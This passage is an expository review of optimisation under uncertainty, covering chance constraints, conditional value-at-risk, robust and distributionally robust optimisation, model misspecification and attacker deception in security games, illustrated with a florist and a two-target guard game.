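An expected value lets good days make up for bad ones, which is reasonable for a florist who sells every day but less so for the designer of a dam. *Chance constraints*, which Charnes and Cooper introduced in 1959, limit the probability of failure. If the florist wants to run out on no more than 5% of days, she must order at least 133 bouquets, whatever they cost.

It matters whether the limit applies to each failure separately or to all of them together. Suppose she opens ten shops with independent demand, and each has enough flowers on 95% of days. All ten have enough on only about 60% of days (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To raise that to 95%, each shop would have to order about 151 flowers.

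When the distribution is too complicated to calculate the probability of failure with a formula, planners can estimate it by simulation. *An introduction to optimization under uncertainty* (Shariatmadar, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for steering a vehicle or other moving system in which the planner draws many random combinations of starting position and later disturbances. The share of draws on which a planned route succeeds approximates its chance of success. If the planner also used those draws to choose the route, that share will tend to be too high, because the route may have been chosen partly for its good luck on those particular draws. Testing the chosen route on new draws gives a fairer estimate.

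A chance constraint limits the probability of failure but not its size. Suppose one supply contract loses $100 on 6% of days and another loses $1,000 on 4% of days, with no loss otherwise. A rule that allows losses on at most 5% of days excludes the first contract and permits the second. *Conditional value-at-risk* accounts for the size of losses by averaging over the worst outcomes. Over the worst 5% of days, the first contract loses $100 on average. The second loses $1,000 on four-fifths of those days and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is $800.

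For a random loss L and a worst share α, the conditional value-at-risk is the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α.

This form is convenient because a solver can choose t and the decision together. If the loss is convex in the decision, the problem stays convex, and standard solvers can handle it.

This kind of protection can be expensive. If the florist buys bouquets at $1 and cares only about the worst tenth of her days, her best order falls from 126 to 73. Her average profit on those days rises from about $523 to $575, but her average profit over all days falls from $865 to $650. Both criteria also assume the distribution is known. The tail is the hardest part to estimate, since the worst 5% of 100 recorded days is only five days.

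### A safety margin for the guard

The florist loses little from small errors, but in the game with one guard and two targets, a small error can change the defender's utility abruptly. Suppose the defender takes 25 independent measurements of the attacker's gain at A, whose true value is 3. Each measurement has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their average, g, has a standard error of 0.2. She treats g as exact and guards A with probability g/(1 + g).

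As before, she gets close to −1/4 if g is below 3 and close to −3/4 if g is above 3. Each happens half the time, so her average utility is about −0.51. She could have guaranteed herself −1/2 by guarding each target half the time, without measuring anything.

More measurements barely help. With 100 measurements the standard error is 0.1, and her average utility is about −0.505. The estimate gets closer to 3, but it is still too high half the time. Her estimate is *consistent*, meaning that it approaches the truth as data accumulate. Her utility would also converge to its value at the truth if it varied continuously with the estimate, but it drops by 1/2 exactly at the true value. In the limit she gets −1/4 half the time and −3/4 the other half, which averages −1/2. This average is the same for any true gain θ above 1, because her utilities on the two sides of the drop, −1/(1 + θ) and −θ/(1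 + θ), always add up to −1.

She can do much better by subtracting a margin from g before choosing her coverage. The table gives her average utility when she does this.

| Margin subtracted | Chance of still being too high | Average utility, 25 measurements | Average utility, 100 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | −0.510 | −0.505 |
| 1 standard error | 16% | −0.345 | −0.337 |
| 2 standard errors | 2.3% | −0.290 | −0.275 |
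| 3 standard errors | 0.1% | −0.296 | −0.271 |

With 25 measurements, a margin of two standard errors cuts her average decision loss from 0.26 to 0.04. She loses less than 0.03 if she underestimates the gain by 0.4, but 0.5 if she overestimates it even slightly. A margin of three standard errors does slightly worse than two with 25 measurements but slightly better with 100, because each standard error is then smaller and the wider margin loses her less. If she always subtracted two, unlimited data would take her only to −0.261, because 2.3% of her estimates would still be too high. To reach −1/4, she would have to subtract more standard errors as the data grow, but slowly enough that the margin shrinks to zero.

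Gan and colleagues break ties by cutting coverage slightly. A slight cut is enough only when the defender knows the attacker's payoffs. When she estimates them, she has to cut coverage by enough to allow for her likely error.

The margin fails if the measurements share a bias. Suppose every source overstates the gain by 0.5. With 25 measurements and a margin of two standard errors, her estimate is still too high 69% of the time, and she gets −0.61 on average. With 100 measurements, the margin is half as wide, the estimate is almost always too high, and her average falls to −0.77. More data makes her worse off because she calculates the margin from the scatter of the measurements, which a shared bias doesn't affect.

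### Correcting for known noise

If the florist had known how inaccurate her hurried notes were, she could have worked out the true spread of demand by subtracting 15² from 25². *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (Hsieh and Gan, 2025) builds a similar correction into *distributionally robust optimisation*, which chooses the decision with the best expected utility under the worst distribution in a given set. The paper assumes that each observation is the true value plus an independent error, and that the decision maker knows the distribution of the errors.

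The usual approach considers every distribution within some distance of the recorded data. Hsieh and Gan use the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. When the records are noisy, more data brings this set closer to the true distribution with noise added, rather than to the true distribution itself. Widening the set enough to include the true distribution also adds many implausible ones. Hsieh and Gan instead take each possible true distribution, add the known noise to it, and keep it if the result is close enough to the recorded data.

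They prove that, with a suitable distance, the worst-case utility calculated this way has a high probability of not exceeding the decision's true average utility. If the distance shrinks at the right rate as data accumulate, the decision approaches the best one under the true distribution. This requires, among other conditions, that the true values lie within known bounds and that the noise does not erase the differences between distributions.

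The "blessing" in the title comes from a third result, which applies when the noise averages zero at every true value. In that case, the new method's worst-case utility is at least as high as that of the usual approach with the same distance. This makes sense for a cautious decision maker, who values variable outcomes less, because noise makes outcomes look more variable than they are. If the noise is biased, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest possible bias.

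The theorem compares two ways of treating the same noisy data, so it does not show that noisy data are better than clean data. In the numerical example, Hsieh and Gan divide a wireless network's transmission power among three types of user, with 70 to 90 observations for each base station, and assume small uniform errors. The higher utility they report for their method is the worst-case value calculated from the model. They did not test the decisions on separate clean data, and they leave the case of unknown noise to future work.

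### Noisy features at the time of decision

A decision maker often cannot describe the noise that precisely. A planner of wind farms may have weather data for a region but not for the site, and a doctor may have only patients' own reports of their habits. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, from July 2026, covers predictions that use such features and requires only a limit, λ, on how far the errors can move the predicted costs. It assumes that costs depend linearly on the features. The effect of a feature error depends on the fitted coefficients, but the method instead allows any shift in the predicted costs of size at most λ. This approximation keeps the calculation manageable but is accurate only when the coefficients roughly preserve the size of the errors.

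If the size of a shift is its Euclidean length, the worst shift adds λ times the length of the decision vector to the cost. Suppose a firm must send 10 tonnes of goods over two roads, with predicted costs of $5.00 and $5.10 per tonne. The plug-in decision sends everything by the road with the lower predicted cost, so swapping the predictions moves all 10 tonnes. With λ = 1, the robust decision minimises the predicted cost plus the square root of the sum of the squared loads, which favours splitting them. It sends about 5.4 tonnes by the cheaper road and 4.6 by the other. The loads now change gradually with the predictions, and a swap moves only 0.7 tonnes.

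In the paper's main experiment, a shipper sends 10 units through a random network of 10 points and 30 links. The researchers fitted each method to 100 accurate synthetic observations and tested it on 100 versions of the data with corrupted features. Average regret was 10.3 for the robust method and 32.5 for the standard one, which trains predictions on decision loss but does not account for noisy features. On a network twice as large, the figures were 7.8 and 28.6. Raising every predicted cost to its own worst case, without changing the optimisation, did worse than the standard method in the main experiment.

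Each corrupted feature, however, could be anywhere between zero and six times its true value, with an average of three times. The experiment therefore shows protection against large errors that are mostly too high, in data built to follow the assumed linear model. It gives little evidence of how much the method would help with small errors centred on zero, such as ordinary measurement noise. When the researchers doubled λ, the robust method still had lower regret in all 100 runs, but by a smaller margin, because the penalty increasingly outweighed the predicted costs.

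## Error from limited knowledge of the model

In the last section, the florist correctly assumed that demand was normally distributed. She had only to estimate its mean and standard deviation, so more records tended to improve her order. Suppose she opens a second shop beside a stadium, where 140 people want a bouquet on match days and 60 on other days. Half of all days are match days. Real demand would vary around these two figures, but fixed numbers keep the arithmetic short. She ignores the fixture list and again assumes that demand is normally distributed.

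A bouquet costs her $4 here and sells for $10, so she should keep adding bouquets until the probability of selling one more falls to 40%. That probability is 50% for every bouquet from the 61st to the 140th, so the best order is 140, with an average profit of $440 a day. She fits her normal distribution by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the mean and standard deviation that make her records most probable. With plenty of records, she gets a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. Both match the true values, but a normal distribution with those values leads her to order 110 bouquets, for an average profit of only $410 a day.

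Sample average approximation would instead have her order the 60th-lowest demand from 100 days of records. The table compares the average daily loss.

| Days of records | Loss with a fitted normal distribution | Loss with sample averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $33 | $40 |
| 25 | $30 | $17 |
| 100 | $30 | $2 |

More data does not correct the fitted model, because no normal distribution has two separate peaks. This is misspecification, which Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, define as the true distribution lying outside the family of models under consideration. As records accumulate, her fit approaches the closest normal distribution and then stops improving.

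With only three days of records, however, the fitted model does better, even though it is wrong. Sample averaging then gives an order of either 60 or 140, depending on which kind of day was more common in those records, while the fitted model usually gives an order in between.

### Fitting the model to the decision

A compromise between these two methods is to keep a family of models but choose the member whose optimal decision performs best on the records, even if another member fits the records better. Elmachtoub and Lam (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, call this integrated estimation-optimisation. In the florist's case it gives the same order as sample averaging, because every order is optimal under some normal distribution. In larger problems the family restricts the available decisions, so the two methods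 differ.

Elmachtoub and Lam prove that fitting the model first and optimising afterwards is better than integrating the two steps, provided the model family contains the true distribution and there is enough data. The integrated method is at least as likely to produce a loss above any given amount, so its average loss is also at least as high. Maximum likelihood uses the data more efficiently when its assumptions hold, which is also why the florist's first shop got a more stable order by assuming normal demand.

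According to *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025), the ranking reverses when misspecification is severe relative to the noise in the data, so that sample averaging does best and fitting first does worst. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, find that under misspecification the integrated method improves the two largest terms in the loss, but that fitting first can still do better when the model is nearly right. A decision maker rarely knows how wrong her model is, so she usually can't choose a method from these results alone. They do suggest that she should trust a simple model less as her dataset grows, since the noise shrinks but the misspecification does not.

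### Averaging over a posterior distribution

A decision maker may have the right family of models but too little data to settle on one member. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, give the example of a self-driving car whose designers know only that its mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg. More accurate weighing would narrow the range. Badings and colleagues see no logical justification for assigning probabilities to the possible masses without some information about how likely each one is. With that information, the designers can take a Bayesian approach.

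The defender with one guard and two targets can do this for the attacker's gain at A. Suppose she starts by thinking that gains of 2, 3 and 4 are equally likely, and her intelligence service then reports a gain of 3. Its reports are right 90% of the time and give each of the two wrong values 5% of the time. She multiplies each starting probability by the probability of getting this report if that value were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives her *posterior* probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Finally, she chooses the coverage with the highest average utility, weighting each possible gain by its posterior probability.

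| Coverage of A and B | Utility if the gain is 2 | If it is 3 | If it is 4 | Posterior average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 2/3, 1/3 | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| 3/4, 1/4 | −0.750 | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.275 | −0.750 |
| 4/5, 1/5 | −0.800 | −0.800 | −0.200 | −0.770 | −0.800 |

As before, ties in the table are broken in the defender's favour. The best coverage on average is (3/4, 1/4), and intermediate coverages do no better. This is also the plug-in decision for the average gain of 3, but averaging utilities is a different calculation from plugging in an average parameter. Before the report, the average gain and the plug-in decision were the same, but with equal probabilities that coverage averages −0.417, which is worse than the −0.333 from (2/3, 1/3). Unless a gain of 4 is very likely, the defender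 should move from (2/3, 1/3) to (3/4, 1/4) only when the probability of a gain of 2 is below one in six.

The same table shows what better knowledge would be worth. If she could learn the gain exactly before committing, she would get −1/3, −1/4 or −1/5, which averages −0.252 under her posterior probabilities. Without learning it she gets −0.275. The difference, about 0.023, is the *expected value of perfect information*. In general it equals

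E[maxₓ u(x; θ)] − maxₓ E[u(x; θ)],

and it is never negative, because a decision maker can always ignore what she learns. It is small here because 90% of the time she would learn that the gain is 3 and change nothing. Before the report, perfect information was worth 0.072, and the report itself was worth 0.044. Had the service reported 4, she would have chosen (4/5, 1/5), and certainty would still have been worth 0.051, since a mistake would then expose B.

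This is the most utility the defender should give up for information, but only if her list of possible gains is right. Suppose the true gain is 1.5, which is not on her list. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the listed values, so as she collects accurate measurements, her posterior concentrates on 2, the closest one. She then guards A two-thirds of the time, and the attacker expects 0.5 from attacking A and 0.67 from attacking B. He attacks B, so she gets −0.67, although she was almost certain she would get −0.33.

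### Robust optimisation over an uncertainty set

If she has no basis for probabilities, the defender can give a range instead. *Robust optimisation* chooses the decision that solves

maxₓ min u(x; θ) over every θ in U,

where U, the *uncertainty set*, contains all the parameter values she wants protection against. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, trace this approach to work by Soyster in 1973. They also link caution about unknown probabilities to Ellsberg's experiments with urns.

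Suppose the defender knows only that the attacker's gain at A is between 2 and 4. If she guards A at most two-thirds of the time, the attacker chooses A whatever his gain, so she benefits from guarding it more. Above two-thirds, an attacker with a gain of 2 switches to B, and her worst case falls below −2/3. The robust coverage is therefore (2/3, 1/3), which guarantees her −1/3. With no information about the gain, the even split, which Gan and colleagues call her maximin strategy, guaranteed her only −1/2.

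If the gain is really 3, the robust coverage gives her −1/3 when she could have had −1/4, and if it is 4 she could have had −1/5. Averaged over her posterior probabilities, her payoff is 0.058 lower than with (3/4, 1/4), but she avoids a 5% chance of getting −3/4.

Only the lower end of the range affects her decision. A range from 2 to 400 would give the same coverage, while lowering the bottom from 2 to 1.5 would cut the guarantee from −0.33 to −0.40. She should therefore focus any effort to narrow the range on the lower end. The guarantee also no longer holds if the gain is even slightly below the range. At a gain of 1.9, the attacker prefers B, and she gets −0.67.

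When several parameters are uncertain, the set of possible values should reflect any known relation between them. Badings and colleagues describe a system that can move to one of two states, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 for the first and between 0.2 and 0.4 for the second. If the decision maker wants the system to reach the first state, the worst case is a probability of 0.6, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and the second cannot exceed 0.4. Ignoring this relation would give a worst case of 0.5.

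### A budget of uncertainty

A set that gives every parameter its own range includes the case in which all of them take their worst values together. If the errors are unrelated, this is extremely unlikely. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) introduced a *budget of uncertainty*, Γ, to exclude such cases. The decision maker sets Γ, the maximum number of parameters that can take their worst values at once.

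Suppose a van can carry 1,000 kg. A firm estimates that each parcel weighs 10 kg, but any parcel may be up to 1 kg heavier or lighter. If the firm ignores the errors, it loads 100 parcels. If it allows for every parcel being 1 kg too heavy, it loads 90. With a budget of 30, it allows for 30 such parcels and loads 97, because 97 × 10 + 30 × 1 = 1,000.

In general, let the constraint be that the sum of aⱼxⱼ must not exceed b, where aⱼ is an estimate that may be off by up to dⱼ. The robust version requires

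Σ aⱼxⱼ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of dⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b.

The extra term is the worst damage that Γ errors can do. For a given decision, it is the optimal value of a linear program, so a standard technique called duality can replace it with a few more variables and linear constraints. A linear problem then stays linear, and the firm can still use an ordinary solver.

Bertsimas and Sim also show how to choose the budget from the risk the decision maker will accept. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability of breaking a constraint with n uncertain parameters is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). For the van, this bound is exp(−900/194), or about 1%. The firm gives up three parcels for this protection and would give up ten for full protection. The bound is cautious, since the actual chance of an overload is about 0.1% even if each parcel is a full kilogram too heavy or too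 light.

The budget works only if the errors are independent. If the depot's scale reads 1 kg too low, every parcel is 1 kg heavier than recorded, and 97 parcels weigh 1,067 kg instead of 970 kg. The budget allows for many small, separate errors but not for one error that affects all the estimates, and limited knowledge of a process often produces an error of that kind.

### Interval security games

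Real security games have far more than two targets, and the defender may be unsure about the attacker's payoffs at all of them. In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) give each payoff a range and maximise the defender's worst-case payoff. They argue that security experts find it easier to give ranges than full probability distributions.

For any coverage, each target has a lowest and a highest possible value to the attacker. Let R be the highest of the lowest values, so that at least one target is sure to give him R or more. He might attack any target whose highest value is at least R, and Kiekintveld and colleagues call the set of these targets the *potential attack set*. The defender is guaranteed at least her lowest payoff over that set.

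In the two-target game with a gain between 2 and 4, if the defender guards A 66% of the time, A is worth between 0.68 and 1.36 to the attacker and B is worth 0.66. R is then 0.68, and B drops out of the set because it is worth less than R. She guarantees −0.34 without relying on favourable tie-breaking. If she guards A 75% of the time, A is worth between 0.50 and 1 and B is worth 0.75, so both targets are in the set and her guarantee falls to −0.75.

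The algorithm tests whether the defender has enough guards to guarantee a given payoff, because searching through every possible attack set would take too long in a large game. Each target needs enough coverage either to make an attack there tolerable or to make the target unattractive, and the algorithm uses whichever takes less. It tries each target in turn as the one that sets R. If the guards suffice, it tests a higher payoff, and otherwise a lower one, halving the range each time. In the experiments, it solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact method took for 300.

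Kiekintveld and colleagues also tested the method when the attacker's payoffs came from known probability distributions. They turned each distribution into an interval around its mean and compared this approach with several alternatives on 300 random games of each type. Using only the mean payoffs did poorly in every case. The interval method did better than the alternatives when payoffs were uniformly distributed, and slightly worse than a slow sampling method when they were normally distributed. The comparison somewhat favours the interval method, because the researchers tried eight interval widths and kept the best for each setting, while the method using mean payoffs had nothing to tune. The best intervals tended to be narrower, relative to the standard deviation, in games with more uncertainty. Intervals that cover nearly every possible payoff can therefore be too cautious when the aim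 is a good average result.

### Combining several kinds of ignorance

A coverage that protects against one unknown may fail because of another. If the defender plans to guard A 66% of the time but her staff deviate by one percentage point, A may get 67% and B 33%. An attacker who gains 2 from a successful attack on A then expects 0.66 from A and 0.67 from B, so he attacks B and she gets −0.67. Planning for 65% allows for the deviation and guarantees her at least −0.36.

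In *Stop the Compartmentalization*, Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014) build a single framework for uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs, the defender's strategy and the attacker's rationality. Uncertainty about the strategy arises because the defender may carry it out imperfectly and the attacker may observe it incorrectly. For rationality, they assume only that the attacker is at least as likely to attack a target as any target that is worth less to him. Their algorithm finds the coverage with the best worst case over all these uncertainties combined.

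Nguyen and colleagues tested the unified algorithm on random games against methods that each handle one kind of uncertainty. With six targets and small amounts of all three kinds, the defender's average worst-case utility was 0.19 with the unified algorithm, −0.06 with the interval method, −0.26 with a method for errors in strategy, and −0.97 with a method for imperfect rationality. They had tuned the interval and strategy-error methods to perform as well as possible. On games with 80 targets, a fully rational attacker, and larger uncertainty about payoffs and strategy, the unified algorithm scored −2.06, compared with about −2.8 for the competing methods.

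The exact algorithm was certain to score highest, because the researchers scored each method on the defender's worst-case payoff, which the algorithm maximises. The results show how much a defender can lose in the worst case by protecting against only one kind of error, but not how the strategies would perform against real attackers. The full version is also slow, taking 85 seconds on games with nine targets, while a faster version that assumes a rational attacker took 0.05 seconds on games with 320.

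Allowing for more kinds of error can also remove the benefit of what the defender knows. In the two-target game, an attacker who is only somewhat more likely to attack the better target might choose each target almost half the time. If he attacks both equally often, the defender gets −1/2 whatever her coverage. Under the weak assumption about rationality, she therefore cannot guarantee more than −1/2, even if she knows the gain is exactly 3.

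### Sets of probability distributions

Robust optimisation ignores how likely each value in the set is. Kuhn and colleagues note that this can make it too conservative, while stochastic programming assumes a precise distribution that decision makers rarely have. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the approach that Hsieh and Gan adapted to noisy records, lies between the two. For a set 𝒫 of distributions, it solves

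maxₓ min E_P[u(x; ξ)] over every distribution P in 𝒫.

In 1958 Scarf applied this idea to the newsvendor problem, using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand. Researchers call the collection of all distributions that share such summary figures a *moment set*. If a bouquet sells for r and costs c, and demand is not too variable relative to the profit margin, the order with the best worst case is

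μ + (σ/2) × (√((r − c)/c) − √(c/(r − c))).

For the stadium shop, this gives an order of 108 bouquets and guarantees an average profit of at least $404 a day, whatever the shape of demand. The worst distribution for this order has only two values, about 67 and 149. Actual demand at the stadium is similar, so the florist earns $408. Her normal model had led her to order 110, so allowing for every shape hardly changes the order, but it gives her a profit figure she can rely on, provided the mean and standard deviation are right.

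The order stays near 108 however many records she collects, because the method uses only their mean and standard deviation. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set always includes implausible distributions that plenty of data could rule out.

A *Wasserstein set* contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε, the *radius*, of the whole recorded dataset. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) shows that for many common cost functions, finding the worst case over this set is an ordinary convex program. The best earlier method needed a slow search that might not find the optimum. Using the worst-case expected cost counters the optimizer's curse because, if the set has a 95% probability of containing the true distribution, there is at least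 a 95% probability that the decision's true expected cost is no higher than the worst-case figure.

The effect on the decision depends on how sensitive each option is to changes in the data. At the stadium shop, each lost customer costs $10 in sales. With a radius of 2 bouquets, the worst case is $20 a day below the recorded average for any order of 60 or more. The drop is the same for all these orders, so the florist makes the same choice as with sample averaging and only lowers her profit forecast.

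For an investor, the penalty differs between portfolios. If returns can take any value and distances are Euclidean, it is ε times the length of the vector of portfolio shares. With a radius ε of 2 percentage points, a portfolio in one asset loses 2 points, and one spread equally over ten assets loses about 0.6. The same kind of penalty led the firm in the last section to split its load between two roads.

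### Choosing the radius

With a radius of zero, the set contains only the recorded data and the method becomes sample averaging. A very large radius makes the method as cautious as robust optimisation over every possible outcome. To choose a radius between these extremes, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use results from statistics to calculate one for which the set contains the true distribution with a given probability. The required radius shrinks as data accumulate, but in the standard bound it shrinks very slowly when there are many uncertain quantities. With ten assets, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data.

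*Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) notes that such values can be unnecessarily large and describes a practical alternative, trying several radii and choosing one by cross-validation. Cross-validation aims at good average performance, so the decision maker can no longer assume the set contains the true distribution with a known probability.

The measure of distance matters as well as the radius. The same paper describes a case in which the measure treats all changes to an outcome as equally large, and no radius gives a better decision than sample averaging. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn criticise another common measure, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. Around a finite dataset, a set defined by this measure contains only distributions that give positive probability to each exact recorded value. If the true quantity varies continuously, each exact value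 has zero probability, so the set never contains the true distribution, however large the radius.

### When the set surrounds a wrong model

Wasserstein sets around the data do not assume a family of models, so misspecification does not affect them. But a decision maker sometimes needs a model, for instance to describe how demand depends on price, and she can put the set around the fitted model. If the model is wrong, a small set may miss the true distribution, but the very large set needed to include it also includes many distributions that are both unlikely and damaging.

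Averaging over a posterior does not solve this. At the stadium shop, a Bayesian who assumes demand is normally distributed becomes increasingly certain that its mean is 100, a level that never occurs. Dellaporta and colleagues propose *robust Bayesian ambiguity sets*, which start from uncertainty about the data-generating distribution itself. The following procedure applies when the decision maker has no prior information about that distribution.

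1. Give the recorded observations random weights, and repeat this many times to produce many slightly different versions of the data.
2. For each version, find the member of the model family that is closest to it.
3. Average all these fitted models into one distribution.
4. Build the set around that average, and choose the decision with the best worst case over the set.

The *maximum mean discrepancy* measures how close two distributions are by comparing the averages of many smooth functions under each and taking the largest difference. With suitable functions, a few observations can change the discrepancy only slightly, however extreme they are. Under maximum likelihood with a normal model, a single extreme value can shift the estimated mean by any amount.

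Dellaporta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the distance between the true distribution and the centre of the set is at most

(the distance from the truth to the closest model in the family) + C,

where C shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n observations. The sum gives a radius large enough to contain the truth. More data removes C, but the other term remains for as long as the family is wrong. The decision maker has to estimate that term somehow, and the theorem does not do it for her.

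One newsvendor experiment closely resembles the stadium shop. Demand has two peaks, but the model is a normal distribution, which has only one. Each run uses 20 observations, and a missing unit costs 8 while a surplus unit costs 3. Over 100 runs, the standard Bayesian methods needed very large sets to perform well, because their fitted models lay between the peaks. The robust method did much better with small sets. Dellaporta and colleagues think this is because some reweighted versions of the data lead to one peak and some to the other, so the average of the fitted models has two peaks even though each model has one.

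However, a method that used no model, only a set around the data, performed just as well. With one product, its average costs were slightly lower for most small radii, although they varied more. With five products, its costs were somewhat lower on average and somewhat less variable. This experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the robust Bayesian set to dropping the model when the only problem is that the model has the wrong shape.

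The method helped more when outliers made up 10% or 20% of the training data but not of the test data. In the newsvendor problem, it achieved a better combination of average cost and variability than all the other methods tested. In a portfolio problem with five assets, 100 observations and outliers in three of the assets, the outliers hardly affected it. At 10% contamination, the set around the raw data did clearly worse for radii below 0.2 and about equally well for larger radii, where the centre of the set matters less.

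The standard Bayesian sets did better in the newsvendor problem when the model was correct and the data had no outliers. The robust method also takes more computing time, both to fit the many reweighted datasets and to solve the final problem. All these tests used simulated data with contamination that the researchers designed. A decision maker with real records would not know the share of outliers, or whether the unusual values were errors or real demand, as on the match days.

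## Error from manipulated utilities

In the contamination tests in the last section, researchers decided how many outliers to add and where. An opponent with an interest in the decision would choose the false evidence himself. In the game with one guard and two targets, the attacker has a clear motive to understate his gain at A, because the defender guards A less when she thinks he gains less there.

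Suppose the attacker's gain at target A is initially 3, and the defender comes to believe that it is 1. The attacker may have chosen his targets as if the gain were 1. He may have chosen them according to his true gain but broken into the defender's files and changed the figures. Or the gain may really have fallen to 1, perhaps because his buyer went out of business.

| Why the defender believes the gain is 1 | Her utility | Her decision loss | Attacker's utility | Effect of observing more attacks |
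|---|---|---|---|---|
| He behaves as if it were 1 | −1/2 | 1/4 | 3/2 | none while he keeps it up |
| He alters her records | −1/2 | 1/4 | 3/2 | reveals the true gain |
| It really falls to 1 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | confirms the estimate |

In each case she guards each target half the time. If the gain really is 1, this coverage is optimal, so she has made no mistake. The attacker also has no reason to make his gain really fall to 1, because he would then get 1/2 instead of the 3/4 he gets when she knows his gain is 3.

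A real change in the attacker's payoffs causes an estimation error only if the defender's estimate is out of date. If she still believed his gain from A was 3 after it fell to 1, she would keep guarding A three-quarters of the time. He would attack B, and she would get −3/4 instead of the −1/2 she could have had. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes poachers whose payoffs change during the year with black-market prices for wildlife products.

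False behaviour and false data are harder to separate when several attackers contribute to one dataset. *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen et al., 2020) studies a deceptive attacker who carries out only some of the recorded attacks, like one poacher among many. Every record is accurate, but his attacks mislead the defender about the other attackers. The honest attackers also dilute his influence. If nine attackers gain 3 at A and a tenth behaves as if he gained 1, a defender who plans for the average of 2.8 guards A 74% of the time instead of 75%. In the paper's experiments, the deceptive attacker still benefited significantly and the defender lost significantly. Statistical methods can limit the harm from a small share of bad data, but not when one attacker supplies all the evidence.

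### How a leader learns a follower's payoffs

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's gain g at A can find it by experiment. She commits to guarding A with probability p, lets him observe this, and notes which target he attacks. He expects g(1 − p) from A and p from B, so g is at least p/(1 − p) if he attacks A and at most p/(1 − p) if he attacks B.

For instance, if he attacks A when p is 0.6 and B when p is 0.8, the gain is between 1.5 and 4. She then tries 0.7, and if he attacks A again, the gain is at least 2.33. If she keeps trying the midpoint of the remaining range, ten more steps make the range about a thousand times narrower. Researchers have designed algorithms that learn the best commitment in this way, but these algorithms assume that the attacker always chooses the target he truly prefers.

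If there are only a few possible kinds of attacker, one observation may be enough to identify which kind it is. In an example from Gan, Xu and colleagues, a ranger can patrol one of two areas each day, and a poacher loses 1 if she catches him. One kind of poacher, here called the specialist, gains 3 from a successful hunt in area 1 but only 1/3 in area 2. The other kind, the generalist, gains 1 in either. If the ranger patrols area 1 on 60% of days, a specialist still hunts there and a generalist goes to area 2.

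An honest specialist would then face a patrol in area 1 three-quarters of the time and get an average payoff of zero. If he goes to area 2 during the test, the ranger takes him for a generalist and divides her patrols equally. He can then hunt in area 1 for an average payoff of 1, while her utility falls from 1/2 to 0. A generalist would be indifferent between the areas when patrols are equal, so his choice doesn't look odd to her. Game theorists call a full set of payoffs a *type*. Gan, Xu and colleagues use the term *imitative deception* for this tactic, in which the follower picks another type and always behaves as that type would.

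### Pretending that a target is worth less

Gan and colleagues apply the idea to the two-target game. The attacker's real gain at A is 3, but he behaves as if it were 1, so he attacks B whenever the defender guards A more than half the time. The defender concludes that his gain at A is 1 and guards each target half the time. An attacker with that gain would be indifferent between the targets, so he can attack A without revealing his real gain. His expected gain doubles from 3/4 to 3/2, and her utility falls from −1/4 to −1/2.

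More data cannot correct the estimate, because the attacker always responds exactly as one with a gain of 1 would. After ten thousand observations, the defender is only more certain of the wrong number. Her model has the right form, unlike the florist's at the stadium, but she has fitted it to faked responses.

The table shows what the attacker can achieve with other pretences, assuming he always acts as the imitated type would. Ties go in the defender's favour, as before.

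| Gain he pretends to have at A | Coverage of A and B | Target attacked | Attacker's true expected gain | Defender's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4/5, 1/5 | A | 3/5 | −1/5 |
| 3 (true) | 3/4, 1/4 | A | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | A | 1 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | A | 3/2 | −1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 | B | 1/3 | −1/3 |

As the attacker lowers his pretended gain towards 1, each reduction draws the guard away from A and helps him. Below 1, the defender protects B better than A and would rather he attacked B. The tie rule then sends him to B, where he expects very little. He doesn't need to choose exactly 1, because he still gets 1.49 if he pretends to gain 1.01.

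A gain of 1 at both targets would make the game *zero-sum*, meaning that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The attacker does best by pretending to care only about hurting the defender.

### Why the defender ends up with her maximin strategy

The defender's maximin strategy is the coverage that guarantees her the highest payoff whatever the attacker does. Here it is the even split, and she can work it out from her own payoffs alone. Gan and colleagues prove that in every security game of this kind, some optimal manipulation leads her to a maximin strategy (their Theorem 3). The attacker may imitate any type that prefers a successful attack to a failed one at every target. Nguyen and Xu independently proved essentially the same result in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (2019).

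To see why, let v be the defender's maximin value, the highest utility she can guarantee. Let fᵢ be her utility if an attack on target i fails, and sᵢ her utility if it succeeds.

1. Whatever type the attacker imitates, the defender expects at least v from the commitment she learns, since she could have chosen her maximin strategy instead.
2. The target he attacks must therefore have coverage of at least (v − sᵢ)/(fᵢ − sᵢ), or zero if that number is negative.
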